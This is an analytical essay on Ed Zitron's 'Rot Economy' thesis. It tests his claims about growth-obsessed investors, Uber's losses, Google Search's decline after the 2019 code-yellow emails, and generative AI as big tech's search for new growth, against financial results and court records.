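# Ed Zitron's "Rot Economy" thesis about growth-obsessed technology companies

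## The 2023 essay and its argument about growth

The Rot Economy is Ed Zitron's name for an economy in which investors reward growth above all else, so companies let their products get worse. He introduced the term in February 2023 in an essay of that title, published in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. He later used it to explain the decline of Google Search and the technology industry's heavy spending on generative AI. Zitron was born in Britain, is chief executive of the public relations firm EZPR, and hosts the podcast Better Offline. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* mentions a book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, due in late 2026. He writes as a polemicist, though he makes a causal argument. Talking Biz News' *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* relays a Financial Times profile in which Tabby Kinder calls his posts "sneering manifestos" and notes their viral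 following.

### From investors to products

Zitron's *The Rot Economy* argued that public and private investors no longer considered whether a business was good and looked only at growth in its revenue, valuation or market share. His first example is Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose shares sank in late 2022 as it spent heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual world. The shares rose by double digits after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, fired 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", even though Facebook's user growth had declined and the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion.

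Executives follow the share price because their rewards depend on it. In Zitron's view, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, earns his pay by finding ways to make the company grow, whatever happens to its search engine. The same incentives shape hiring. Companies recruit in bulk to catch a surge in demand, then lay people off when it ends, and investors punish neither the bad planning nor the layoffs. According to the essay, Microsoft laid off 1,000 people around 2020, hired 23,000 a year or so later, and laid off 10,000 a few months after that.

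Zitron argued that the pressure to grow also makes products worse. A company that must show more revenue every quarter, and has no better idea, can take more from its existing customers. He said Google did this with search, and that Facebook and Instagram became "endlessly profitable and utterly useless". Finally, innovation suffers, because investors fund whatever looks like growth and pass over useful services with modest profits. Zitron would prefer companies to accept that growth has a limit and become stable businesses that no longer expand.

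Meta is an awkward example for a theory about growth, because investors sold its shares while it was spending on a speculative new market and bought them when it cut costs, as people who care about profit would. The episode does support Zitron's narrower point that the share price recovered without any improvement in what Meta offered its users.

### Why a share price depends on growth

The first link in the chain needs no foolish investors. A share is a claim on future payouts. Suppose a company will pay D dollars per share next year, the payout then grows at a constant rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r. Each future payout counts for less the longer they have to wait for it, so the share is worth D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … and so on. As long as g is smaller than r, the series adds up to a short formula:

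P = D/(r − g)

If a share pays $5 next year and investors require a 10% return, its price is $50 if they expect no growth and $100 if they expect 5% growth. Half of the $100 price therefore depends on growth that has not happened yet. This also explains why executives dread a slowdown. If expected growth slips from 5% to 4%, the price drops to about $83, a loss of 17%, though the company may not have lost any customers.

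All this is textbook finance, not Zitron's own argument, but it comes with a qualification that matters for his thesis, because growth usually costs money. Suppose a company earns $5 a share and pays it all out, and its shares trade at $50. If it must keep half its earnings to grow at 5%, the payout falls to $2.50 and the price is $2.50/(0.10 − 0.05), which is still $50. The growth adds nothing because the reinvested money earns only the 10% that investors could have had elsewhere. If reinvested money earned 20%, the company could grow just as fast by keeping a quarter of its earnings, and the share would be worth $75. Investors who follow the formula therefore pay more for growth only if the reinvested money earns more than 10%.

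Zitron therefore needs a stronger claim than the textbook's. He has to show either that investors no longer check whether growth will lead to profit, or that companies get their profitable growth by making products worse. The formula cannot settle the second claim, because it counts revenue from a better product the same as revenue from an extra advertisement. Growth can also mean that more people want the product. Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company that the essay singles out for attack, carried 2.1 billion trips in the last quarter of 2022, by its own count. In the third quarter of 2026, it carried 4.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That near doubling in under four years is hard to attribute to rot alone.

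### Losing money and making money from a worse product

The essay treats two different failures as one. Uber, the office-rental company WeWork and the venture-funded crypto start-ups grew without making a profit, while Google and Facebook made enormous profits from products that, in Zitron's judgement, had deteriorated. Both failures may come from a love of growth, but they harm different people.

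If a ride costs $20 to provide and the passenger pays $15, investors cover the other $5, and the passenger has a bargain for as long as they are willing to do so. The investors lose, and so does any taxi firm that has to charge the full cost. Passengers lose only later, if the rivals have gone and the fare goes up. When a search engine shows more advertising and worse answers, its users lose at once and its shareholders gain. Those shareholders have not misjudged anything, because the profits they paid for are real.

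This is a problem for Zitron's remedy, which is for investors to value businesses that earn money. He wrote that a company which can never make a profit "deserves to die". Investors who took that advice would have stopped funding WeWork sooner, but they would not have objected to Google. Their impatience for profit might well have pushed a loss-making company towards more advertisements and higher prices.

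Zitron's account of venture capital concerns growth without profit. A venture fund buys shares in a young private company and earns its return by selling them at a higher price, either to an acquirer or through a stock-market listing. The company need not have made a profit by then. Zitron concluded that venture investors pick companies that look sellable rather than good companies. Crypto let investors sell sooner, because its markets would value ideas with hardly any business behind them; he cites $41 billion of venture money invested in crypto in 18 months. He also cites Adam Neumann, under whom WeWork's value fell from a nominal $47 billion to $2.9 billion. Neumann then raised money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz for a housing start-up that he struggled to describe.

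One fair reply is that the last buyers of the shares bear the loss if profits never come, and investors did turn against WeWork eventually, and it collapsed. Venture funds also expect most of their investments to fail and rely on the few that succeed, so a list of failures does not prove the method unsound. But part of the complaint still holds, because people who sell early or negotiate well on the way out keep their money whatever happens afterwards. Neumann left WeWork with $200 million in cash, according to Zitron's *The Era Of The Business Idiot* (2025).

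### Testing the claim about Uber

Zitron wrote that companies like Uber "should not exist", and that Uber had never made a profit and "may never turn a profit". He cited its net loss of $1.21 billion "last quarter", which investors had overlooked because gross bookings, the total value of what customers spent through the app, grew by 19%.

Those two figures come from different quarters. The loss is from the third quarter of 2022, for which Uber reported 26% growth in bookings. The 19% is from the fourth quarter, for which Uber reported net income of $595 million. Zitron cited the wrong figure, but he was right that Uber's business was still losing money in early 2023. Uber lost $142 million from operations in the fourth quarter, and its net income included a pre-tax gain of $756 million, mostly from a higher valuation of shares it held in other companies. The third-quarter loss had been increased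 by a $512 million write-down.

The forecast fared worse. City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit* put the 2023 operating profit at $1.1 billion, after a loss of $1.8 billion the year before, and Uber's later results extend the series to 2025. The net figures below come from the annual accounts in edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*.

| Year | Profit or loss from operations | Net profit or loss |
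|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −$1.8 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2024 | $2.8 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2025 | $5.6 billion | $10.1 billion |

The operations column is the most reliable, because falls in the value of Uber's shareholdings accounted for $7.0 billion of the 2022 net loss, and one-off tax benefits inflated net profit by $6.4 billion in 2024 and $4.9 billion in 2025. The trend is still clearly upward, and it continued in the third quarter of 2026, when operating profit was $1.4 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer.

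Zitron said "may", so he did not strictly make a prediction. But he argued that Uber should not exist because its losses showed that its business could not work, and that inference was wrong. He also expected labour law to end the model, and pointed to Britain, where drivers had already won a minimum wage, pensions and paid holidays. Uber as a whole became profitable after the British ruling, although the British business's contribution cannot be determined from group figures. Three profitable years also do not prove that the earlier losses were money well spent.

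How Uber became profitable is more interesting for the thesis than the fact that it did. In late 2022 Uber attributed its better margins partly to higher volume and partly to "a meaningful reduction in driver supply investments". Sales and marketing fell from 4.8% to 3.6% of bookings because the company gave consumers fewer discounts, promotions and refunds. Advertising revenue had reached a rate of more than $500 million a year. Uber's service became less of a bargain as the company became profitable. A company can grow without profit and later profit from a less generous product, which is a better argument than the one Zitron made about Uber at the time.

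### The guarantee about layoffs

Zitron also guaranteed in the essay that every company then making mass layoffs would hire in large numbers within the next few years, then make mass layoffs again soon after.

Zitron's guarantee is demanding because Meta, Microsoft and Google must each go through a hiring wave and then a second round of cuts for it to hold. It also sets no firm deadline, only "the next few years". In December 2024, Zitron wrote in *Never Forgive Them* that Microsoft under Satya Nadella had laid off tens of thousands of people in three years. But that total includes the 10,000 layoffs from early 2023 that prompted the guarantee, and it is not evidence of mass hiring in between. Testing the prediction requires headcounts as well as layoff announcements, and even a year-end headcount would not show that a company had fired 10,000 people and hired 10,000 others in the same year.

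A repeat of the cycle would not prove his explanation either. Zitron himself blames cheap money for the pandemic hiring spree. If companies hire when borrowing is cheap and cut jobs when it is expensive, interest rates could cause the cycle without any special obsession with growth. To separate the two explanations, one would want to know whether companies with steadier employment did worse on the stock market under the same rates, but the essay doesn't make that comparison.

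### Bad laptops and distant managers

*Never Forgive Them* shifted the argument from the stock market to people's everyday use of technology. Its main example is the best-selling laptop on Amazon, a $238 Acer with an old processor and 4 gigabytes of memory, which Zitron bought in November 2024. He timed how long it took to set up. It took almost two minutes to reach the setup screen. Windows then made him create a Microsoft account, offered him personalised advertising with every option already switched on, and advertised Microsoft's cloud storage. After about 20 minutes, he faced another 33 minutes of updates. The start menu contained links to Booking.com and to an email program that was not installed.

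Zitron concludes that millions of people experience computing this way, and that escaping it costs money they may not have. The second point is more original, since complaints about software usually come from people with good laptops. The test is weaker as evidence of decline, because it involved one machine and Zitron did not time a cheap laptop from 2014 for comparison. Much of the slowness comes from cheap parts, which would be slow under any economic system. But Microsoft chose to require an account and show advertisements. Zitron's plausible explanation is that laptop sales have been falling for over a decade and the companies need revenue from somewhere.

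The essay also describes an internal Facebook document from 2017 in which an engineer reported that engagement had begun to fall sharply and that nobody had noticed, because the company was watching time spent in the app. This is a small-scale example of the Rot Economy, in which people base decisions on a number that no longer measures what it was supposed to.

In the 2025 essay, Zitron argues that these conditions put the "Business Idiot" in charge, a manager who has risen by resembling a manager and has little contact with the work or the customers. He traces this to the doctrine of shareholder value, which he associates with the economist Milton Friedman. If the share price is the only goal, managers don't need to understand the product. They buy software from people like themselves for staff who will have to use it. He argues that generative AI appeals to these managers because its output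 looks like work to people who have little contact with the work itself.

Zitron cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. Only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and 64% of the executives acknowledged that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the value. This is good evidence of herd behaviour, but less clearly of incompetence, because an able executive who is unsure about a new technology might also buy early. Johnson & Johnson, another of his examples, appears to have managed its AI projects competently. It found that 10 to 15% of its AI uses produced about 80% of the value, and narrowed its efforts accordingly.

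The two later essays are also hard to reconcile with the first. In 2023 Zitron portrayed executives as good at raising the share price, but by 2025 he portrayed them as hardly knowing how their businesses function. Perhaps a person can be skilled at pleasing investors and ignorant of everything else, but then Zitron would need to explain how someone so ignorant can squeeze a product so profitably.

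### The comparison with enshittification

Readers often compare the Rot Economy to enshittification, the writer Cory Doctorow's name for the decline of platforms that first serve users, then business customers, then only shareholders. Doctorow puts more weight on weak competition and on users who cannot easily leave. Zitron calls the theory excellent and "for the most part right", but he thinks Doctorow credits the companies with too much strategy, where he sees a run of short-term decisions. He also doubts that platforms ever favored business customers, because he reads the evidence about Google's advertising business as showing that Google treated them badly too. He thinks the three stages fit Facebook or Spotify better than Microsoft or Salesforce, which have no clear split between consumers and business customers. In his view, the pursuit of growth drives companies to enshittify.

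Zitron's point about strategy is hard to reconcile with the same essay's repeated claims that the harm is intentional. His point about Microsoft also works against him. Asked why offices use software that nobody likes, he answers that Microsoft's monopoly lets it sell everything in one cheap bundle, so it has to please the boss who signs the contract and can neglect the employee who uses the product. Doctorow could have given the same explanation, which relies on market power and the differing interests of buyer and user.

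The pursuit of growth does not explain on its own why customers stay. Nearly all listed companies want to squeeze their customers, but many can't do it for years without losing them. A restaurant chain with impatient shareholders would also like to charge more for smaller portions, but it mostly can't, because there is another restaurant across the street. In *Our society is in the thrall of dumb management, and functions as such*, Doug Belshaw makes a related objection to the 2025 essay. He prefers Doctorow's account because, he argues, it was the policy environment that changed, allowing Zitron's bad managers to flourish.

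Zitron has a partial answer, because *Never Forgive Them* blames both "a combination of monopolies" and growth-at-all-costs thinking. The theories fit together reasonably well if growth supplies the motive and weak competition the opportunity, but they suggest different remedies. If the motive is the main problem, investors need to value companies differently and boards need to change how they pay executives, and Zitron offers no mechanism for either beyond public anger. If the opportunity is the main problem, competition law and rules that make it easier to switch services could improve products even while shareholders remain as greedy for growth as he says they are.

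## Google Search, Prabhakar Raghavan and the 2019 emails

In April 2024, Zitron applied his theory to Google Search. *The Man Who Killed Google Search* uses internal emails from the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google to argue that the company's advertising and finance managers deliberately made search worse to earn more money. Zitron's hero is Ben Gomes, who joined Google in 1999 and became head of Search in 2018, and his villain is Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran advertising in 2019 and took over Search in 2020.

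The press had reported the emails in the autumn of 2023, when Gomes testified. The Star ran Bloomberg's account as *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, and Gizmodo covered the testimony the same week. Zitron later blamed Raghavan and added a theory about what Google did to its search results.

### The code yellow

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, two advertising executives, declared a "code yellow", Google's internal term for an urgent problem that takes priority over other work. They had seen "steady weakness in the daily numbers" and expected to miss the quarter's revenue forecast by a wide margin. The source for their email is a copy that Darin Fisher (2019), an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, forwarded to Gomes. They attributed the expected shortfall to much slower growth in queries, or searches, than forecast, new money-making features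 arriving slightly later than the year before, and weakness among some advertisers and industries. They wanted someone from Search and Chrome to find out what had happened to the queries.

Gomes and his colleagues had already been arguing about growth for several days. The finance department wanted a few million more daily users in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, an engineering vice president in Search, objected that he had no way to produce a precise number of users. On 6 February Gomes (2019) wrote to Thakur and Nick Fox, the head of product for Search, that they were "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries, but not lost revenue. "I am getting concerned that growth is all we are thinking about", he concluded.

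In the same email, Gomes said it was good to aspire to more queries and more users, but added that he could be persuaded either way. Three months earlier, Gomes (2018) had told the same two colleagues that a focus on growth was right, provided they first translated it into a benefit for users. He objected to how Google measured growth and to how close Search had come to the advertising business.

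The code yellow ended after seven weeks, on 22 March, but Raghavan was still worried. He wrote to Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had dealt with the revenue problem (RPM is advertising revenue per thousand queries). But the "core query softness" continued, and he thought the plan for the year would need "drastic steps on the query side". Lawyers read the email aloud at the trial, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023).

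Gomes drafted a reply and emailed it to Fox and Thakur on 23 March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023). He was annoyed, and wrote that most of Search's staff were already on growth projects, to the point where he worried about neglecting research. He said he could easily increase queries for a while in "user-negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction, but "the easy ways are almost all bad". Gomes testified that he did not believe he sent this reply to Raghavan.

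### Why a better search can bring in less money

Fox explained the disagreement to his colleagues by comparing Google to a factory. A factory's revenue is the price of its widgets times the number it sells. The advertising team looked after the price and thought the Search team was doing too little about the quantity. In Google's terms:

Revenue = queries × RPM / 1,000

Suppose people use a search engine for 100 million tasks a day, such as finding a plumber or checking a date, and the RPM is $40. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale.

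| Quality of results | Queries per errand | Queries a day | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.5 | 150 million | $6.0 million |
| Better | 1.2 | 120 million | $4.8 million |
| Worse | 1.8 | 180 million | $7.2 million |

The better search engine loses a fifth of its revenue at first. It recovers the money only if satisfied users bring it 125 million errands a day instead of 100 million, which may take years. The worse engine earns more than before until about a sixth of its errands go elsewhere. A manager with a quarterly target would find the bottom row tempting.

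Thakur made the same argument using the analogy of a shopping mall. His team wanted customers to return often and to finish each visit quickly, which could mean they looked at fewer products. He expected this to be beneficial in the long run. But he also told Fox and Gomes that they could not fine-tune the number of queries without abandoning their work on efficient searches.

The example exaggerates the temptation because it assumes that every query earns Google the same amount. Someone who searches three times for a plumber will probably still hire only one. At the trial, a government lawyer, citing a Google presentation, suggested to Gomes that 78% of the company's revenue came from needs that took one or two queries. Gomes did not recognise the figure. If it is right, Google does not make most of its money from long, frustrating searches.

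Gomes also won at least part of the argument. He testified that he and Raghavan agreed on a new measure, the "semantic user need", which groups related queries. Searching for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as two queries but one need. The number of needs can rise while the number of queries falls, as Gomes wanted. Zitron's article leaves out this agreement, which fits poorly with a story in which Raghavan simply defeated Gomes.

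### Zitron's reading of the emails

Zitron calls Raghavan the "true mastermind" of the code yellow, but this is an inference. Dischler and Venkataraman declared it and put Darshan Kantak and Sunita Verma in charge of the work. Raghavan was the head of advertising and the first listed recipient, so he may well have approved it beforehand, but the emails do not show that it was his idea. Zitron also wrote that the new revenue features were "significantly behind", while Dischler and Venkataraman had written "slightly behind".

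Zitron's treatment of Fox is more misleading. In *Requiem for Raghavan*, published in October 2024, he wrote that Fox told Gomes that making search more profitable was "the new reality of their jobs". Fox had actually written that the requests from advertising and finance were unlikely to stop, and asked whether this was their new reality and how Search had handled it in the past. A few days earlier, he had told Gomes and Thakur that his instinct was to keep their existing approach, and noted that the advertising team's methods led to two and a half screens of ads on a phone.

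Zitron's most serious charge concerns a March 2019 update to Google's ranking system, after which some sites that earlier updates had pushed down began to get more traffic again. He wrote that he was "guessing", but that the timing "heavily suggests" Google responded to the code yellow by undoing work on the quality of its results.

Google called this "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a trade publication. It said the update was meant to improve results and had not rolled back its spam protections, and that its advertising systems do not affect organic (unpaid) results. It also cited Gomes's testimony that turning off spelling correction was among the "things that we would never do". Zitron asked in reply how more traffic to previously suppressed sites could be anything other than a rollback.

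A ranking system weighs many signals at once, so a site can also rise because Google has changed how it judges some other quality, or because the site has improved. Traffic figures alone cannot separate these explanations from Zitron's. Raghavan's email also fits Zitron's account poorly. On 22 March, Raghavan, the head of advertising, was still complaining that nothing had relieved the shortage of queries, which is odd if Google had damaged its results that month to get more of them. He credited the rescue to revenue per query, which was his own department's business.

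Google's denial doesn't rule out pressure from its advertising managers, though. They could press the Search team for more queries even if the advertising software were entirely separate from the ranking system, and the emails leave little doubt that they did. Gomes was testifying for Google about a draft he had written in anger. His explanation that he was listing absurd options to make a point is believable, but he had also written that if the company wanted to "go there", they should discuss it.

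### The rollback in the browser

In *Requiem for Raghavan*, Zitron answers Google's denial by noting that Dischler had discussed rollbacks. Dischler did write about a rollback in May 2019, but it would have undone changes the Chrome team had made to the browser's address bar seven months earlier. Those changes were causing people to make fewer searches.

This exchange may be the best evidence for the Rot Economy in the whole case, though it does not support the theory about the March update. Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team had written that everyone agreed the rollback would be worse for users. Some users in a trial of the old design had reported it as a bug. Dischler (2019) asked his colleagues to reconsider anyway, and wrote, "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He warned that without more queries, Google would disappoint Wall Street again and "get punished pretty badly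 in the market", and that a further fall in the share price would hurt morale.

Dischler, a senior executive, was considering a change that his colleagues thought was bad for users, and he gave the share price as a reason. He was uneasy about it, writing that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want to poison any team's culture. Sabharwal resisted and offered other changes that he thought would both raise queries and help users. The exchange is evidence of pressure on the product, but it breaks off before they reach a decision, so it doesn't show that the product was harmed.

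Dischler also mentioned that Search was helping to speed up a new mobile layout, due by the end of May, that would be "very revenue positive". In May Google redesigned its mobile results, replacing the green label on advertisements with a small black one so that the advertisements looked more like ordinary links. Zitron guessed that this was how Google began to hit its targets after the code yellow. Dischler does not describe the layout, but its due date matches the timing of the redesign. The redesign came too late to have ended the code yellow in March.

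### Whether worse results pay

In 2020, Google deliberately lowered its search quality for about three months to test the effect on revenue, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found the company to be an illegal monopolist. Quality fell by one point on the IS score, Google's internal measure based on human ratings, and search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%.

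The court treated the loss as small and as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would lose more by letting its product deteriorate. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, disagreed publicly in May 2025. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2025), he wrote that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones. He also argued that Google runs such experiments because it cares about quality, and he found it perverse to use them as evidence that it has no reason to care.

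Moulton has a point about the dollar amount. Google's search business brought in about $104 billion in 2020, so a loss of that size across a full year would come to between $700 million and $1 billion, which most companies would work hard to avoid. But a rise of about 1% in Google's revenue per query would offset it. The percentage matters more here because the court was asking whether fear of losing customers disciplines Google.

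In this experiment, worse search results lost Google money, which is a problem for Zitron because the bottom row of the table above predicts a short-term gain. Moulton attributes the loss to people attempting fewer tasks when results are worse. A company with these figures has little reason to sabotage its ranking, but it might reasonably decide against an expensive improvement, or accept somewhat worse results in exchange for a more profitable page. Three months is also a short time for people's habits to change, and Moulton warned that short-term and long-term measures of use can point in opposite directions.

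Advertising is different, because adding more of it does raise revenue at first. A Google witness conceded this in testimony before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), but said Google does not add more because a 2015 study by its own researchers had found that too many ads drive users away. That is a sound reason for a company planning for the long term to hold back, but Dischler's May 2019 email was about a single quarter.

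### Other reasons for the decline

People inside Google were complaining about search results before the code yellow. In December 2018 Vint Cerf, a Google employee who had co-invented the internet's basic protocols, told Gomes that Google seemed "to be forgetting a lot of old stuff". Cerf had just used Microsoft's Bing to find something Google had missed. Gomes replied that Google was ahead of Bing on its own measurements, but that its push for fresher results might have made them less relevant. One failed search proves little about overall quality, but this one may have had an ordinary engineering cause, and it happened while Gomes was in charge.

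Spam is a larger rival explanation. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, at universities including Leipzig and Weimar, followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), they reported that most results contained affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web have them. All three search engines had trouble with such pages. Raghavan cannot be responsible for Bing's results, so at least part of the problem comes from people writing pages to rank well in search engines.

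The study cannot show whether Google declined after 2019, because it began years later and covered only product reviews. It also predates the AI summaries that Google added to its results in 2024. Moulton puts the blame on a shrinking online market for good writing and on users who expect more than they used to. Google has its own reasons to stress spam. Its appeal against the antitrust ruling includes a declaration that describes the open web as "filled with spam" to argue against sharing data with outsiders, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*.

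Google's monopoly explains why it could get away with a decline in search, whatever caused it. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) restated its finding that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside it. Google could also raise revenue without changing the search results. A slide deck headed *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes the 2024 ruling's finding that Google had profitably raised advertising prices "substantially above the competitive level". Some of the "heroic RPM engineering" may therefore have harmed advertisers rather than people searching.

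The case for blaming Raghavan is weakest on the disguising of ads as search results. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls that when he worked at Google in 2013, he asked a search engineer there about changes to the background colour of ads. The engineer said that every test that made ads look slightly more like results earned a lot more money, but some employees did not want to confuse users, so the change would come over several years, in steps too small for anyone to fight. Luu thinks this is what happened, and that it would have happened whoever ran Search.

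This is one person's memory of one conversation, but the redesigns Zitron describes, on phones in May 2019 and on desktop in January 2020, fit the pattern. Both came before Raghavan took over Search. Luu offers the story as an argument against Zitron, and it does weaken his portrayal of Raghavan as a villain. But it fits Zitron's broader theory rather well, since a long series of profitable tests can gradually make a product worse without anyone planning it.

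### Raghavan's promotion and removal

Raghavan became head of Search in June 2020, and Gomes moved to Google's education business. Zitron calls this a coup, but the two men had held equal rank and both reported to Pichai, the chief executive, so Pichai presumably made the decision. The reason for it does not appear in the 2019 emails. Zitron also cites Raghavan's time at Yahoo, where he worked on search from 2005 to 2012 while the company's market share fell from 30.4% to 13.4%. But Yahoo was competing with Google when Google was at its strongest, and Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, agreed in 2009 to replace the company's search technology with Bing.

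Zitron cites Google's revenue growth, which reached 61.58% in 2021, as evidence that Raghavan squeezed the product for money. That figure compares the second quarter with the same quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had cut advertising and Google's revenue had shrunk. Most of the jump would probably have happened under Gomes as well.

In October 2024 Google made Raghavan its chief technologist, a title Zitron considers ceremonial, and Nick Fox succeeded him as head of Search. Zitron attributes the move to slowing growth and to embarrassing AI launches earlier that year. Slowing growth is the less convincing reason, because by Zitron's own figures growth had recovered from 0.96% in late 2022 to more than 13% by the time Raghavan moved.

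## Generative AI as a search for new growth

Zitron's June 2024 essay *The Rot-Com Bubble* extends the thesis from old products that get worse to new ones that, in his view, nobody asked for. For decades the technology industry kept finding hyper-growth markets, new product categories such as smartphones and cloud computing that were large enough to raise even a giant company's revenue quickly. Zitron thinks the industry has probably run out of them. Investors still pay for growth, so companies have settled on generative AI as the next big market and push it into every product, whether or not customers want it.

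### From smartphones to chatbots

A very large company needs a very large market to keep growing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $307 billion in 2023, so it needed another $31 billion to grow by 10% the following year. Zitron's example of a business on that scale is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. By his figures, its revenue grew from about $600 million in all of 2010 to $24 billion in the first quarter of 2024.

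Zitron argues that technology companies are running out of new users. Only 100 million more people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, gave him figures showing that visits to Google had fallen by 5.3% since 2021, to Amazon by 11.6% and to Facebook by 27.7%. A company with fewer visits can still grow by earning more from each one, and he suggests that this is why Google and Facebook kept changing their products.

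Technology executives had looked for growth elsewhere before generative AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the HoloLens 2 headset "an absolute breakthrough" in 2019. In 2021 he said he "could not overstate" the importance of the metaverse, and two years later Microsoft dropped it for AI. Meta spent $36 billion on its metaverse, by Zitron's count. Promoters of cryptocurrency said it would replace money, and promoters of NFTs, tradable digital certificates of ownership, said they would replace physical collectibles. According to The New World, Cory Doctorow also thinks technology companies have looked for a growth story first in crypto, then in the metaverse, and now in AI.

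Zitron thinks generative AI caught on because it has "the hint of utility", enough for companies to present it to investors as the next Amazon Web Services. His examples of forced adoption begin with Recall, a planned Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so people can search their past activity. He compares it to a screen recorder that a hacker might install. Google added AI answers to its search page, and some of them recommended eating glue and rocks. Meta's assistant posed as the parent of a gifted child and recommended schools to real parents. *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) adds examples from a Las Vegas trade show, including televisions with Google's image generator and an assistant for Lenovo computers that its presenter used to summarise notifications.

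These examples are good evidence that companies released AI features early and that some worked badly, but weaker evidence that customers didn't want them, because Zitron gives no figures on use. It would help to know how many people keep such a feature when they can easily turn it off, or would pay for it separately.

His own figures for Amazon Web Services also weaken the claim that the markets have run out. A business with $600 million in revenue would have added only about 0.2% to Alphabet's 2023 revenue. Few people in 2010 would have picked it as the next giant market, so the lack of an obvious successor in 2024 is weak evidence that none will emerge.

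### Whether growth had run out

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the big technology companies "really know how to grow" any more. He also named Google and Microsoft. Luu quotes the talk and responds with the companies' revenue and operating profit (profit before tax and investment gains). The table below uses Luu's figures up to June 2026 and, for the latest quarter, figures from Meta (2026), Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, with the change from a year earlier.

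| Period | Meta revenue | Meta profit | Alphabet revenue | Alphabet profit | Microsoft revenue | Microsoft profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 135 (+16%) | 47 (+62%) | 307 (+9%) | 84 (+13%) | 228 (+12%) | 101 (+21%) |
| 2024 | 165 (+22%) | 69 (+48%) | 350 (+14%) | 112 (+33%) | 262 (+15%) | 118 (+17%) |
| 2025 | 201 (+22%) | 83 (+20%) | 403 (+15%) | 129 (+15%) | 305 (+17%) | 143 (+21%) |
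| January–June 2026 | 117 (+30%) | 42 (+10%) | 230 (+23%) | 80 (+30%) | 173 (+18%) | 79 (+19%) |
| July–September 2026 | 65 (+26%) | 13 (−37%) | 128 (+25%) | 41 (+30%) | 92 (+19%) | 46 (+21%) |

Zitron was wrong about revenue. All three companies were growing faster in 2024 than in 2023, and faster still in 2026. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $164.5 billion for 2024 and $201.0 billion for 2025, which matches Luu's totals.

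Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter, although its revenue rose by 26%. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes most of the fall to a $9.89 billion charge that Meta took after settling with U.S. states over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11%, still far less than revenue. In the previous quarter, profit fell by 8% while revenue grew by 28%, because costs rose by 55%.

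The evidence for Meta's decline was Similarweb's estimate for Facebook, which counts browser visits but not app use. Luu considers such third-party figures useful only as a very rough guide, and notes that most other estimates show Facebook's monthly users increasing. Meta stopped publishing that number in December 2023, so outsiders can't be sure whether Facebook alone is growing or shrinking. Meta's apps together averaged 3.64 billion daily active people in September 2026, 3% more than a year earlier.

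Zitron's point about the limited supply of new users is better supported. Meta's user numbers are growing slowly, and nearly all its revenue growth comes from earning more per user. Its quarterly revenue per daily user rose from about $14.50 to $17.75 in a year.

### More advertising or new products

If companies make their products worse because it is profitable, as the first half of the thesis holds, they should have less need to search desperately for something new. Luu makes this objection about Google. If Raghavan did raise revenue by making search worse, users might eventually leave, but in 2024 Google would have had more money coming in and less reason to panic. Rising revenue therefore fits Zitron's account of decay but counts against his account of desperation.

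Zitron could reply that a company which shows more advertisements and charges more for them has not found a new product. For Meta, this is easy to check:

Advertising revenue = daily users × ads per user × price per ad

Meta's growth came almost entirely from its old business, advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) delivered 14% more ads at a 12% higher average price, which together account for the whole 28% rise in revenue (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). Daily users increased by 3%, so the average user saw roughly 11% more ads. In the third quarter, advertising still brought in $63.1 billion of the company's $64.6 billion in revenue.

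That does not prove Meta's apps got worse. People may see more ads because Meta packs them more tightly or because they spend longer in the apps. The number of ads per minute of use would distinguish the two explanations. A higher price per ad may mean advertisers lack alternatives, or that each ad now sells more. If the cost of winning a customer stayed flat while the price per ad rose, the ads were working better. Separately reported revenue from products that did not exist in 2022 would test Zitron's claim about new markets more directly than any of these ad measures.

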